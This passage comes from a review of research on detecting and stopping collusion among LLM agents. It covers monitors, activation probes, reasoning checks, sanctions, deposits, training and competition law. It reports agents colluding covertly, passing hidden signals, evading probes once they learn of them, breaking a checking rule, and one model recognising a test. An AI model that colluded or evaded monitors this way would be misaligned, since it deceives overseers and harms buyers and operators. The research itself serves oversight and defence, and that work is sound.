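Judges do worse against agents that are careful about what they write. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some models could identify a willing partner through vague public remarks. When set to flag 5% of ordinary agents, 31 of 36 monitoring set-ups caught fewer than half of the successful pairs. Rose and colleagues tested judges on a card game in which two of the four players secretly helped each other. Claude Sonnet, given examples of collusion from a different task, caught only 11 of 20 collusive games. Judges could tell collusive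 games from the others only after seeing examples of the same kind of hidden signal, which a real monitor would seldom have.

Statistical tests can check whether agents' messages predict events they shouldn't, regardless of what the messages mean. Ghanem proposes a set of such tests for platforms where the agents belong to different companies, so no monitor can see inside all of them. One test measures how well the wording of one supplier's bids predicts which supplier wins. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the monitor shuffles the agents' identities many times and repeats the calculation. If the real data predict the winner 70% of the time, and the shuffled data average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the real result is four standard deviations above the shuffled average. Other tests look at word frequencies, the time between messages and the order of tool calls,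 so the timing of an agent's messages may reveal collusion even if the agent disguises its wording.

A strong dependence can have an innocent cause. For example, a supplier with an idle factory may write keener bids and also win more often. How well the tests work is unknown because Ghanem has designed the experiment but so far reports only placeholder results.

### Reading the written reasoning

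Most LLM agents can write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads it may learn of a plan before the agents carry it out. In the checking game, agents' private reflections often gave a warning one episode ahead. A common worry is that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) asked whether accurate reasoning would be enough to expose collusion.

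Lee and Park put nine models into the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used, with two or three sellers and 300 rounds. In the two-seller market, another model read each seller's reasoning and listed its claims about cause and effect, for example that the rival's price influenced its own. Statistical tests on the record of prices, sales and profits identified which quantities helped to predict which others. Lee and Park then measured what share of all the distinct links appeared in both the reasoning and the record. If the reasoning contains three links and the record four, with two in common, the overlap is two out of five, or 0.4. In the three-seller market, they compared the rivals a seller mentioned with the rivals whose prices helped to predict its own. They also checked whether sellers that described their aims as competitive or cooperative priced accordingly.

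Models could describe their reasoning accurately and still collude. The most collusive model was honest about its cooperative aims but explained poorly what drove its prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of its pricing in the three-seller market, where the links it stated matched the observed ones perfectly, yet it charged more than the competitive price in both markets.

Lee and Park reasonably conclude that reading the reasoning can't be the only safeguard. In their subtitle they go further and claim that it cannot detect collusion, but a seller that accurately describes its cooperative aims has written down what a monitor is looking for. GPT-5 is the harder case, because fierce competitors also pay attention to rivals' prices. But its perfect match is less impressive than it sounds, because three sellers have only six possible links between them, and a link counted as stated if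 a seller referred to a rival in about 2% of rounds.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its words. To build one, researchers record activations from agents they know to be colluding and from honest agents. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d,

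where z₁ to z_d are the activations, rescaled to a common range, and w₁ to w_d are the weights. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer. With just three, of 2, −1 and 0.5, and weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0, the score is 2.2.

The monitor must then combine the agents' scores into one score for the group. It can take the highest score or, if it expects two colluders among four agents, subtract the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two. For scores of 2.2, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, the first method gives 2.2 and the second gives 2.0.

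Rose and colleagues released NARCBench, a benchmark for such probes, in April 2026 and have since revised it. They trained their probes on 50 committee scenarios, on subjects from organ transplants to military decisions, in which four agents discuss two options and vote. In the collusive version, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option. They then tested the probes, without retraining them, on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news, and on the card game with hidden signals.

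The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows the worst and best of five ways of combining the agents' activations or scores.

| Model | Committees | Six other tasks | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
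| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

With the best method, the probes did very well in the card game, where judges did poorly. But an operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work. Taking the highest score separated Qwen's card games perfectly but reached only 0.74 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also produced no usable collusion in three of the six other tasks.

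A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. On the six other tasks, the best method for Llama caught 38% of collusive runs when the researchers allowed it to flag 1% of honest ones. In the card game, a different method caught all collusive runs at the same false-alarm rate. These figures are rough because each test had at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit in practice allowed no false alarms.

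### Detecting collusion or the instruction to collude

Every colluder in NARCBench had an instruction to collude, and no honest agent did. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) suspected that the probes were detecting the instruction, whether or not an agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts by varying the names, wording and tone, but that can't distinguish a probe that detects the instruction from one that detects a decision to follow it.

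Mohsin and Rahman ran the same 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents and added several kinds of innocent episodes that resemble collusion. The last column shows how often all the agents with special instructions voted for the target, the option colluders try to push through.

| What some of the agents received | Episodes | All voted for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collude | 1,000 | 41% |
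| The same instruction, with a note that they have decided to refuse | 300 | 4% |
| An honest reason to coordinate in private | 600 | 2% |
| A preference for the target that they may state openly | 150 | 1% |
| Nothing, but a public notice about costs favours the target | 150 | – |
| Nothing | 700 | – |

They always tested probes on scenarios and wordings that were not in the training data. They also checked the committee results with a second task, in which a board reviews faulty code.

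The first pitfall Mohsin and Rahman found is that a monitor can infer collusion from the outcome. If collusion counts only when all the colluders vote for the target, a monitor that sees the vote needs little other information. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote. The AUROC of LLM judges was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every committee before it votes and include the 588 attempts that failed. NARCBench kept only the 36 of its 50 collusive committees in which both colluders voted as planned and their messages showed coordination. Mohsin and Rahman say NARCBench also scored committees after the vote, although its revised text is inconsistent about this.

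The second pitfall, that a detector may respond to the presence of the instruction to collude, is the most damaging. A probe built by NARCBench's method couldn't distinguish colluders from agents that were given the same instruction and refused (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of agents with no special instructions.

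They then trained a stronger probe with refusers and honest coordinators among its innocent examples. This probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts included one extra sentence, the note about their decision, and the probe may have relied on that. To find out, the researchers ran the model on the same messages again without the instruction, the note or the private chat. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the code reviews and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe hadn't been trained on colluders' messages without the instruction.

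Another comparison avoids that difficulty because all the agents had the same instruction. The probe flagged 90% of the episodes in which they acted on the instruction and 59% of those in which they made no private deal and didn't vote for the target.

The third pitfall concerns comparisons with monitors that read text. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a monitor that read only the public discussion had little to detect. Mohsin and Rahman built a reader that was given the option every agent favoured in every round, and it caught 5% of attempts. In the same study, a judge and a program that counts words both caught more, which contradicts Mohsin and Rahman's treatment of 5% as the most that any reader of the public record could catch.

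| Monitor, before the vote | Attempts caught when 1% of innocent episodes raise an alarm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of public positions | 5% | 0.68 |
| Probe built by NARCBench's method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Judge, Qwen3-14B | 10% | 0.67 |
| Program that counts words | 20% | 0.68 |
| Judge, Mistral-Small-24B | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% | 0.91 |
| Stronger probe | 86% | 0.99 |

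The broader point still holds. The stronger probe did better largely because the activations contained traces of a secret instruction that the other monitors did not have access to. The silent attempts also matter less than you would expect from their number, since they make up only 19% of successful attempts.

### What probes can still detect

Some of the signal does come from the agents' decisions. Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them they could choose whether to go along; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart can't rely on the instruction, because both groups received it. The probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93 in the main experiment and 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction.

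This probe is still a weak alarm. It misses more than half of all attempts, and its worst false alarms come from honest agents that coordinate in private. It seems to respond partly to private agreement of any kind. More training examples didn't help.

In the test most favourable to the probes, no agent was instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman instead trained a copy of the model on replies from earlier colluders to give it the goal. Agents running on this copy voted for the target 96% of the time in a pilot, and agents running on a copy trained on honest replies never did. The stronger probe separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe with 0.93. Both still worked well on messages written before any agent had argued for the target in public.

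Turning those scores into alarms was harder. At the threshold set on the earlier committees, the stronger probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal but also 21 to 28% of the innocent groups. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14%. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected leftover traces of the colluders' writing style instead of a goal.

Some evidence suggests that the model uses what the stronger probe detects. When the researchers erased the probe's pattern of activations while colluders were writing, the colluders' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the probe's pattern to agents that had refused didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the pattern represents an active goal more than a decision to act on that goal.

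Probes also became less reliable when agents knew about them. In one version of the test, recall (the share of attempts that a monitor catches) fell from 87% to 71% when agents learned that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when colluders also had instructions to evade the monitor. False alarms nearly disappeared at the same time, so the operator could recover much of the loss by lowering the threshold for flagging an attempt.

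Collusion that nobody has ordered is a much harder test for probes. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance in the checking game of Shi and colleagues, where two agents accept each other's work without the evidence the rules require. Rose and colleagues tried five methods in their own version of the game. The best reached 0.73, but three were at chance. These results may reflect the game as much as the probes, since many of the agents probably broke the rule independently and there may have been no shared plan to detect.

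The two teams disagree about whether the agents' words alone would have been enough to detect collusion. A word-counting program reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the episodes Shi and colleagues released, because those agents discussed what they were doing. In the other team's runs, a judge found collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. That judge searched the agents' explanations and reflections, not the messages between them, and the team counted a round as collusive even if only one agent broke the rule. The results may therefore differ because the teams looked in different places.

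A probe that mainly detects instructions is still useful when the operator can't see the instruction, for instance because an attacker has hidden it in a document the agent reads. To use the probe, the operator needs access to the model's activations, which a company normally has only for models it runs itself.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Let p be the share of episodes that are collusive, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of innocent episodes that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

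pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is collusive and the monitor detects 90% of collusive episodes. Among a million episodes, it catches 900 of the 1,000 collusive ones. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the 999,000 innocent ones.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
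| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% would give investigators about 55 false alarms for every real case, while a rate of 0.1% would give them roughly one. At the 0.1% rate, the free-choice probe detects only 24% of attempts, so about 19% of its alarms would be correct.

Rates this low are difficult to measure. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894 innocent episodes, so a 0.1% rate means about four false alarms. The rates also change from task to task. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on one of their two tasks gave 2.5% or 4% on the other, depending on which task it was set on. They recommend resetting the threshold on honest episodes from each new task, which requires the operator to know that those episodes are honest.

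The problem is much smaller where collusion is common. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would have raised 630 correct alarms and 25 false ones. A monitor that is nearly useless for screening all of a company's agents can therefore still be very good for investigating a group already under suspicion.

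A second check can make a monitor with many false alarms useful. Suppose a reviewer examines every alarm from the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate, and confirms 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. The reviewer then confirms 810 real cases and about 500 false ones, so 62% of the confirmed alarms are correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both mistake honest private coordination for collusion, the reviewer will confirm the monitor's errors.

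A monitor can also wait for more evidence about the same group. Rose and colleagues describe a test that starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by how much more likely the latest score is under collusion than under innocence. If the alarm goes off only at 1,000, an innocent group has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever setting it off, however long the monitoring lasts. If every score is three times as likely under collusion, the alarm goes off after the seventh episode, when the value reaches 2,187. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work. The guarantee requires accurate knowledge of how innocent groups score, and the method can't help against agents that collude only once.

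## Preventing collusion and ending it once formed

After a monitor correctly detects collusion, someone still has to end it. Some remedies work without detection because they remove something the coalition depends on, such as profit, trust between members or a clear view of what other members are doing. Idowu and colleagues sort the measures used against human cartels into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. An agent's owner can copy it, wipe its memory or rename it, which weakens some of these measures more than others.

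| Measure | Example among people | Version for AI agents | If the owner can copy, reset or rename the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A fine of €2.93 billion for European truck makers in 2016 | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from a platform | Works only if the owner pays, or if the agent has paid in advance |
| Leniency | Immunity for the truck maker MAN, which revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | Fails if a new name already cancels the penalty |
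| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on electricity bids | Logs of messages, tool calls and memory, with random audits | Auditors can rerun a copy, but lose track of a renamed agent's past |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Fewer messages, delayed data, changing partners | Mostly works, though copies may coordinate without messages |
| Governance | Independent observers at tenders, staff rotation | Staged release, outside audits, a power to shut agents down | Needs a record of who owns each agent and what has changed in it |

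The simplest response when an agent changes its name is to hold its owner responsible, since a company can't be copied as easily as its software. This is harder on platforms where anyone can open an account without proving who they are.

### Taking away the profit

A penalty deters collusion if its size, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the two-product market that Lin and colleagues designed, two firms that each take one product earn 1,800 per round instead of 1,444, a gain of 356. A fine of 35% of a round's profit, or 630, deters them if they expect to pay it at least 57% of the time. If the fine is the whole profit, a 20% chance of paying it is enough.

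*Institutional AI* compares three versions of this kind of market. The first has no rule against collusion. In the second, each agent's prompt prohibits it. In the third, a simple program checks the public figures every round for warning signs, such as a firm concentrating on one product or dominating its sales. The program first warns the firm, then fines it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and as a last resort suspends it for several rounds. A firm that returns to competitive behaviour earns credits that reduce its fines.

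The researchers ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
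| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference. GPT-5 Mini's average grade was worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). But when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents cut their prices almost to cost. The effect of such an instruction evidently depends on the market and the wording as well as the model.

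Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The threat alone was seldom enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The agents also read a notice every round that explained their status and how to improve it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the explanation. In the checking game, a fine with an explanation reduced one model's collusion far more than the same fine without one.

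Buyers may have gained less than the grades suggest. The program punished specialisation and concentration, and the researchers measured success by the same two quantities, so agents could have improved their grades while still holding back output. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines probably caused part of that drop. These sanctions can also discourage useful specialisation. Under competition in Lin's market, the higher-cost firm makes more than a third of each product, so a firm that left production to its rival only because the rival could produce more cheaply would appear to be colluding.

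*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested sanctions that the agents didn't know about. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in the market of Fish and colleagues, with the same profit and sales prompts. In one version, a regulator deducted damages from each seller's profit. The deduction grew with the seller's accumulated overcharge and with the chance of detection, which rose with prices. The agents saw only their reduced profit. In other versions, the prompt warned them that somebody was monitoring the market, or a third seller joined and set random prices near the competitive level. The table shows average prices on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly).

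| Intervention | Profit prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the profit prompt, damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and the deduction averaged only about 5% of the sellers' profit in the later part of the runs. But there were only seven runs for each prompt and intervention, and Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts rather than the interventions. The regulator also knew the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

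The third seller had the largest effect, partly because it took customers from the other two. Garra measured the three-seller version against a lower competitive price, 1.38 instead of 1.47, and the agents still priced below it. Such low prices help buyers in the short run, but a regulator that wants sellers to stay in business may not want prices that low.

### Giving members a reason to confess

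Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. Harrington's repeated game with fines shows the effect of leniency. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 each earn 10 per period by colluding, and a seller that undercuts its partner earns 20 once. Each period they face a 15% chance of being convicted and fined 40, which is an expected fine of 6.

| Choice | Value to the seller |
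|---|---|
| Keep colluding | (10 − 6)/(1 − 0.85 × 0.9) = 17 |
| Undercut the partner and stay silent | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Undercut the partner and confess first | 20 |

Without leniency, both sellers keep colluding, but with it, each does best to undercut the other and confess. A seller that expects its partner to confess should confess too, because staying silent would bring a fine of 40. If both confess at the same time, each has an even chance of immunity, so its expected fine is 20.

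The incentive to confess in this example disappears if an owner can avoid paying the full fine. If the agent's account holds only 15 and the owner abandons it after a conviction, the expected fine falls to 2.25 per period. Colluding is then worth about 33, more than the 20 from confessing.

Idowu and colleagues also doubt that an agent can confess to collusion if it does not know it is colluding. This problem is serious for simple learning programs but smaller for LLM agents, which often describe what they are doing. The agents that accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log told Cahyono's auditor the truth about its absence in the same episodes, so an operator may sometimes learn a good deal by asking the agents.

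A different scheme, by Banerjee, protects a seller that fears retaliation. As Idowu and colleagues describe it, a platform promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, only if the others cut theirs to punish it. If every seller believes the promise, they all rush to cut prices first, and the platform never has to pay. Agents might also abuse such schemes by colluding and taking turns to report each other for the reward.

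Deposits deal with both the missing fine and the sham report. In the scheme that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose for robots and other agents that share physical work, every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first member of a coalition to report it with valid evidence receives the deposits of the others. If n agents collude, each deposit is H and each agent would earn G while colluding, reporting pays at least as well as colluding when

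(n − 1)H ≥ G.

If five agents would each earn 4,000, a deposit of 1,000 is enough, but with two agents the deposit has to be 4,000. An agent gains nothing by changing its name, because it has to leave its old deposit behind and pay a new one. Agents also gain nothing by taking turns to report. If three agents each report once, each wins two deposits and loses two.

Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents sharing 1,000 tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All three models always colluded when there was no deposit. At the least random setting, Gemini stopped at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the most random setting, only a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 brought collusion close to zero in every model. Honest agents earned about 7,000 over the whole simulation, so even a deposit of 2,000 would tie up more than a quarter of their income. Deposits this large could keep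 small newcomers out, which helps cartels last.

The reward and the reporter's anonymity both reduced collusion. With a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when other agents could find out who had reported them. Without the reward, the rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000. Cryptography hides the reporter among all ten agents, but in a coalition of two, each member will know who gave the evidence. Colluders can also demand deposits from each other and keep the deposit of anyone they suspect of reporting.

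An agent that makes a false accusation loses its deposit. A manager tests each report by watching whether the accused carry out the reported plan. In the simulation, false accusers earned about 6,000, less than honest agents, but the simulated manager apparently never misjudged a report. A real coalition that learned of a report could drop its plan, and the honest reporter would then lose its deposit. Liu and colleagues expect the coalition's internal deposits to compensate the reporter, which assumes the coalition has such deposits and pays them out.

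Ending collusion had a mixed effect on useful work. When two agents had blocked others from reaching their tasks, reporting raised the share of completed tasks from 62% to the normal 70.5%. When colluders had divided tasks among themselves, reporting lowered the share slightly, from between 72% and 73.5%, because their arrangement was unfair but efficient. Liu and colleagues also report that deposits kept accuracy on eight sets of test questions at exactly 100% of its normal level, for every model and attack. This result is so uniform that it looks more like an assumption than a measurement, namely that nobody attacks once there are deposits.

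### Changing who takes part and what they can see

A cartel needs to see whether its members keep their promises. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can secretly undercut the agreed price and win the contract before anyone can react. Idowu and colleagues suggest similarly limiting what agents can see, such as by showing them only delayed averages of rivals' prices or changing their names between rounds. These limits also hinder honest teamwork and scatter the evidence that auditors and reporters need.

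New participants can also disrupt an agreement they never joined. Until 2012, three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans, but when Free Mobile entered the market, all three launched budget brands to keep their customers. By contrast, using models from different companies has given only weak protection against collusion.

A single existing seller can have a similar effect if it changes how it sets prices. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study N sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to supply. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. At first, AI agents set all the prices and their strategies form an equilibrium, which may hold the price at 1. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, which over a long game earns an average profit at least nearly as high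 as the best single price would have earned. Collina and colleagues use this seller to model a person who sets prices by hand.

Suppose ten sellers share the market equally, so that each earns 0.1 per round.

1. In an equilibrium no seller can gain by switching strategy, so the seller that switches still earns at most 0.1.
2. Because it has no regret, no fixed price would have earned it more than 0.1 either.
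3. A fixed price of 0.5 earns 0.5 in every round in which all the rivals charge more. That can therefore happen in at most a fifth of the rounds.
4. The same argument applies to every other price, and together these limits hold the average market price to (1 + ln N)/N.

The limit is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for 100. A limit of the same order holds whenever the seller that switches earned no more than the median profit. If M sellers switch, the price can't exceed roughly M/e^(M−1), whoever they are and whatever the others do. This is 0.41 if three sellers switch and 0.09 if five do.

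The effect on the price depends on which seller switches. In some equilibria, the most profitable seller already slightly undercuts the others, who hold back for fear of each other. If that seller switches, the price can stay near 1. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators audit sellers with low profits as well as those with high profits.

The theorem also fails if the other agents notice the change and settle on a new equilibrium, because they can then keep the price near 1 however many sellers there are. LLM agents that read the price history may well notice. The result is a good reason to include some independent sellers in the market when testing for collusion, but not to rely on a single one to protect buyers.

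### Training agents to follow the rule

When two agents that check each other's work collude, stopping the reward or replacing one agent often doesn't end the collusion. Wiping all their memory also erases the useful things they have learned. Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents in the same checking game, where accepting work without its log earns more reward.

One could keep that reward and add a penalty for approving faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and approving faulty work costs an extra λ. If a share p of the work is correct, accepting without the log still pays unless

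λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The extra penalty has to grow as agents get better at their tasks. It has to exceed 11 when 87% of the work is correct, and 36 when 95% is correct.

The training method, PROVE, avoids this by rewarding the evidence behind a verdict. An agent that has the complete log earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it earns 0 for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, even if the work is correct. PROVE also credits each message and private reflection according to the verdicts it affects, and separately rewards solving tasks so that the agent doesn't neglect its own work. During training, the agents still see the misleading feedback of the original game.

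Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on fewer than 200 interactions of six episodes each. On ten new sequences of ten episodes, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in task success. When they left out the reward for solving tasks, task success fell. The reduction persisted when they reworded the rule and when they doubled or halved the message limit.

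Once the log arrived, the trained agents accepted work as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. When the message limit allowed the log through, the share of verdicts that accepted work based on it rose from 40.5% to 50.5%. Trained agents also wrote fewer reflections that relaxed the rule, and when they did write one, they accepted work in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

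Every copy of a trained model inherits the change, and a memory wipe doesn't undo it. But the method requires a rule that a program can check, such as one requiring the log to arrive in full. It also doesn't fix a bad rule. For example, if the log can't get through, a trained agent rejects all the work it reviews, even though most of it is correct.

### What competition law reaches

A company wants the agents that check its work to be honest. But if its pricing agent colludes with a rival's, the company makes more money and has no reason to retrain the agent, so pressure to end collusion in markets has to come from the law.

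In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Neither law stops a company from watching its rivals' prices and responding independently. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from a machine-learning conference, notes that tacit collusion is largely legal across the major economies, mainly because people find it hard to collude without talking.

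Two agents that agree on a minimum price by email leave the kind of evidence that courts already accept. So do rivals that feed private data into shared pricing software, a practice the US Department of Justice has examined. The law has a gap for tacit collusion, such as that between the pricing agents Fish and colleagues studied, where customers overpay but there may be no agreement to prosecute.

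Authorities have begun to narrow this gap. In 2025, California passed a law that helps plaintiffs who allege collusion but have no direct evidence of a conspiracy. The Federal Trade Commission has investigated pricing algorithms, including some that Amazon used, that may have drawn competitors into raising prices. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. It did not fine them, but it made them stop publishing non-binding price plans. That remedy could suit agents that signal through a public listings board. None of these steps makes it illegal for independent agents to arrive at high prices by watching each other.

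### Certifying agents before they set prices

The position paper proposes to close the gap by requiring AI agents that reason in text to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The company would have to show that its agent competes, or the law would treat using the agent as a sign of intent to collude.

In the paper's experiments, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 colluded tacitly even when their prompts told them not to, so a company's instructions may be no guide to what its agent will do. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or fierce competition without another LLM noticing the difference in their written reasoning. If neither the prompt nor the reasoning is reliable evidence, a regulator has to test how the agent behaves.

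Critics object that collusion in small simulated markets may not carry over to real ones, where demand shifts and new rivals appear. The paper responds that real markets also have features that help cartels, such as predictable seasons and stable competitors, and that nobody can measure collusion precisely in a market whose demand is unknown. This is a fair defence of simulation as research, but it creates a problem for certification, which would depend on the same simulations. An agent might also recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in its simulated vending business.

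Another objection is that the law would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a rival's price. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is rare and hard to prove, and that this reason no longer applies if agents can collude tacitly with ease. That is a good argument for changing the law, but a certifier would still have to decide which responses to a rival's price are acceptable. The regret audit of Hartline and colleagues is one possible standard.

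Some critics think economic evidence is enough for courts, as it has been in other cases of suspected coordination. According to the paper, courts would then find collusion where there is none and miss real collusion, because prices can be high for unrelated reasons. Others would rely on audits, randomised decisions and competition between AI suppliers. The paper responds that even small, freely available models collude despite considerable randomness, and that companies will prefer whichever agent earns them the most. The experiments with enforced sanctions weaken this response, since penalties reduced collusion, at least where the regulator knew what competition looked like.

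A certificate would also have to specify what it covers. In several experiments, small changes in wording changed prices a lot, and the same model behaved differently with different rivals. If a certificate lapsed with every new prompt or model update, compliance could become too expensive for small sellers. But if it stayed valid, a company could have a competitive agent certified and then change the agent's instructions.
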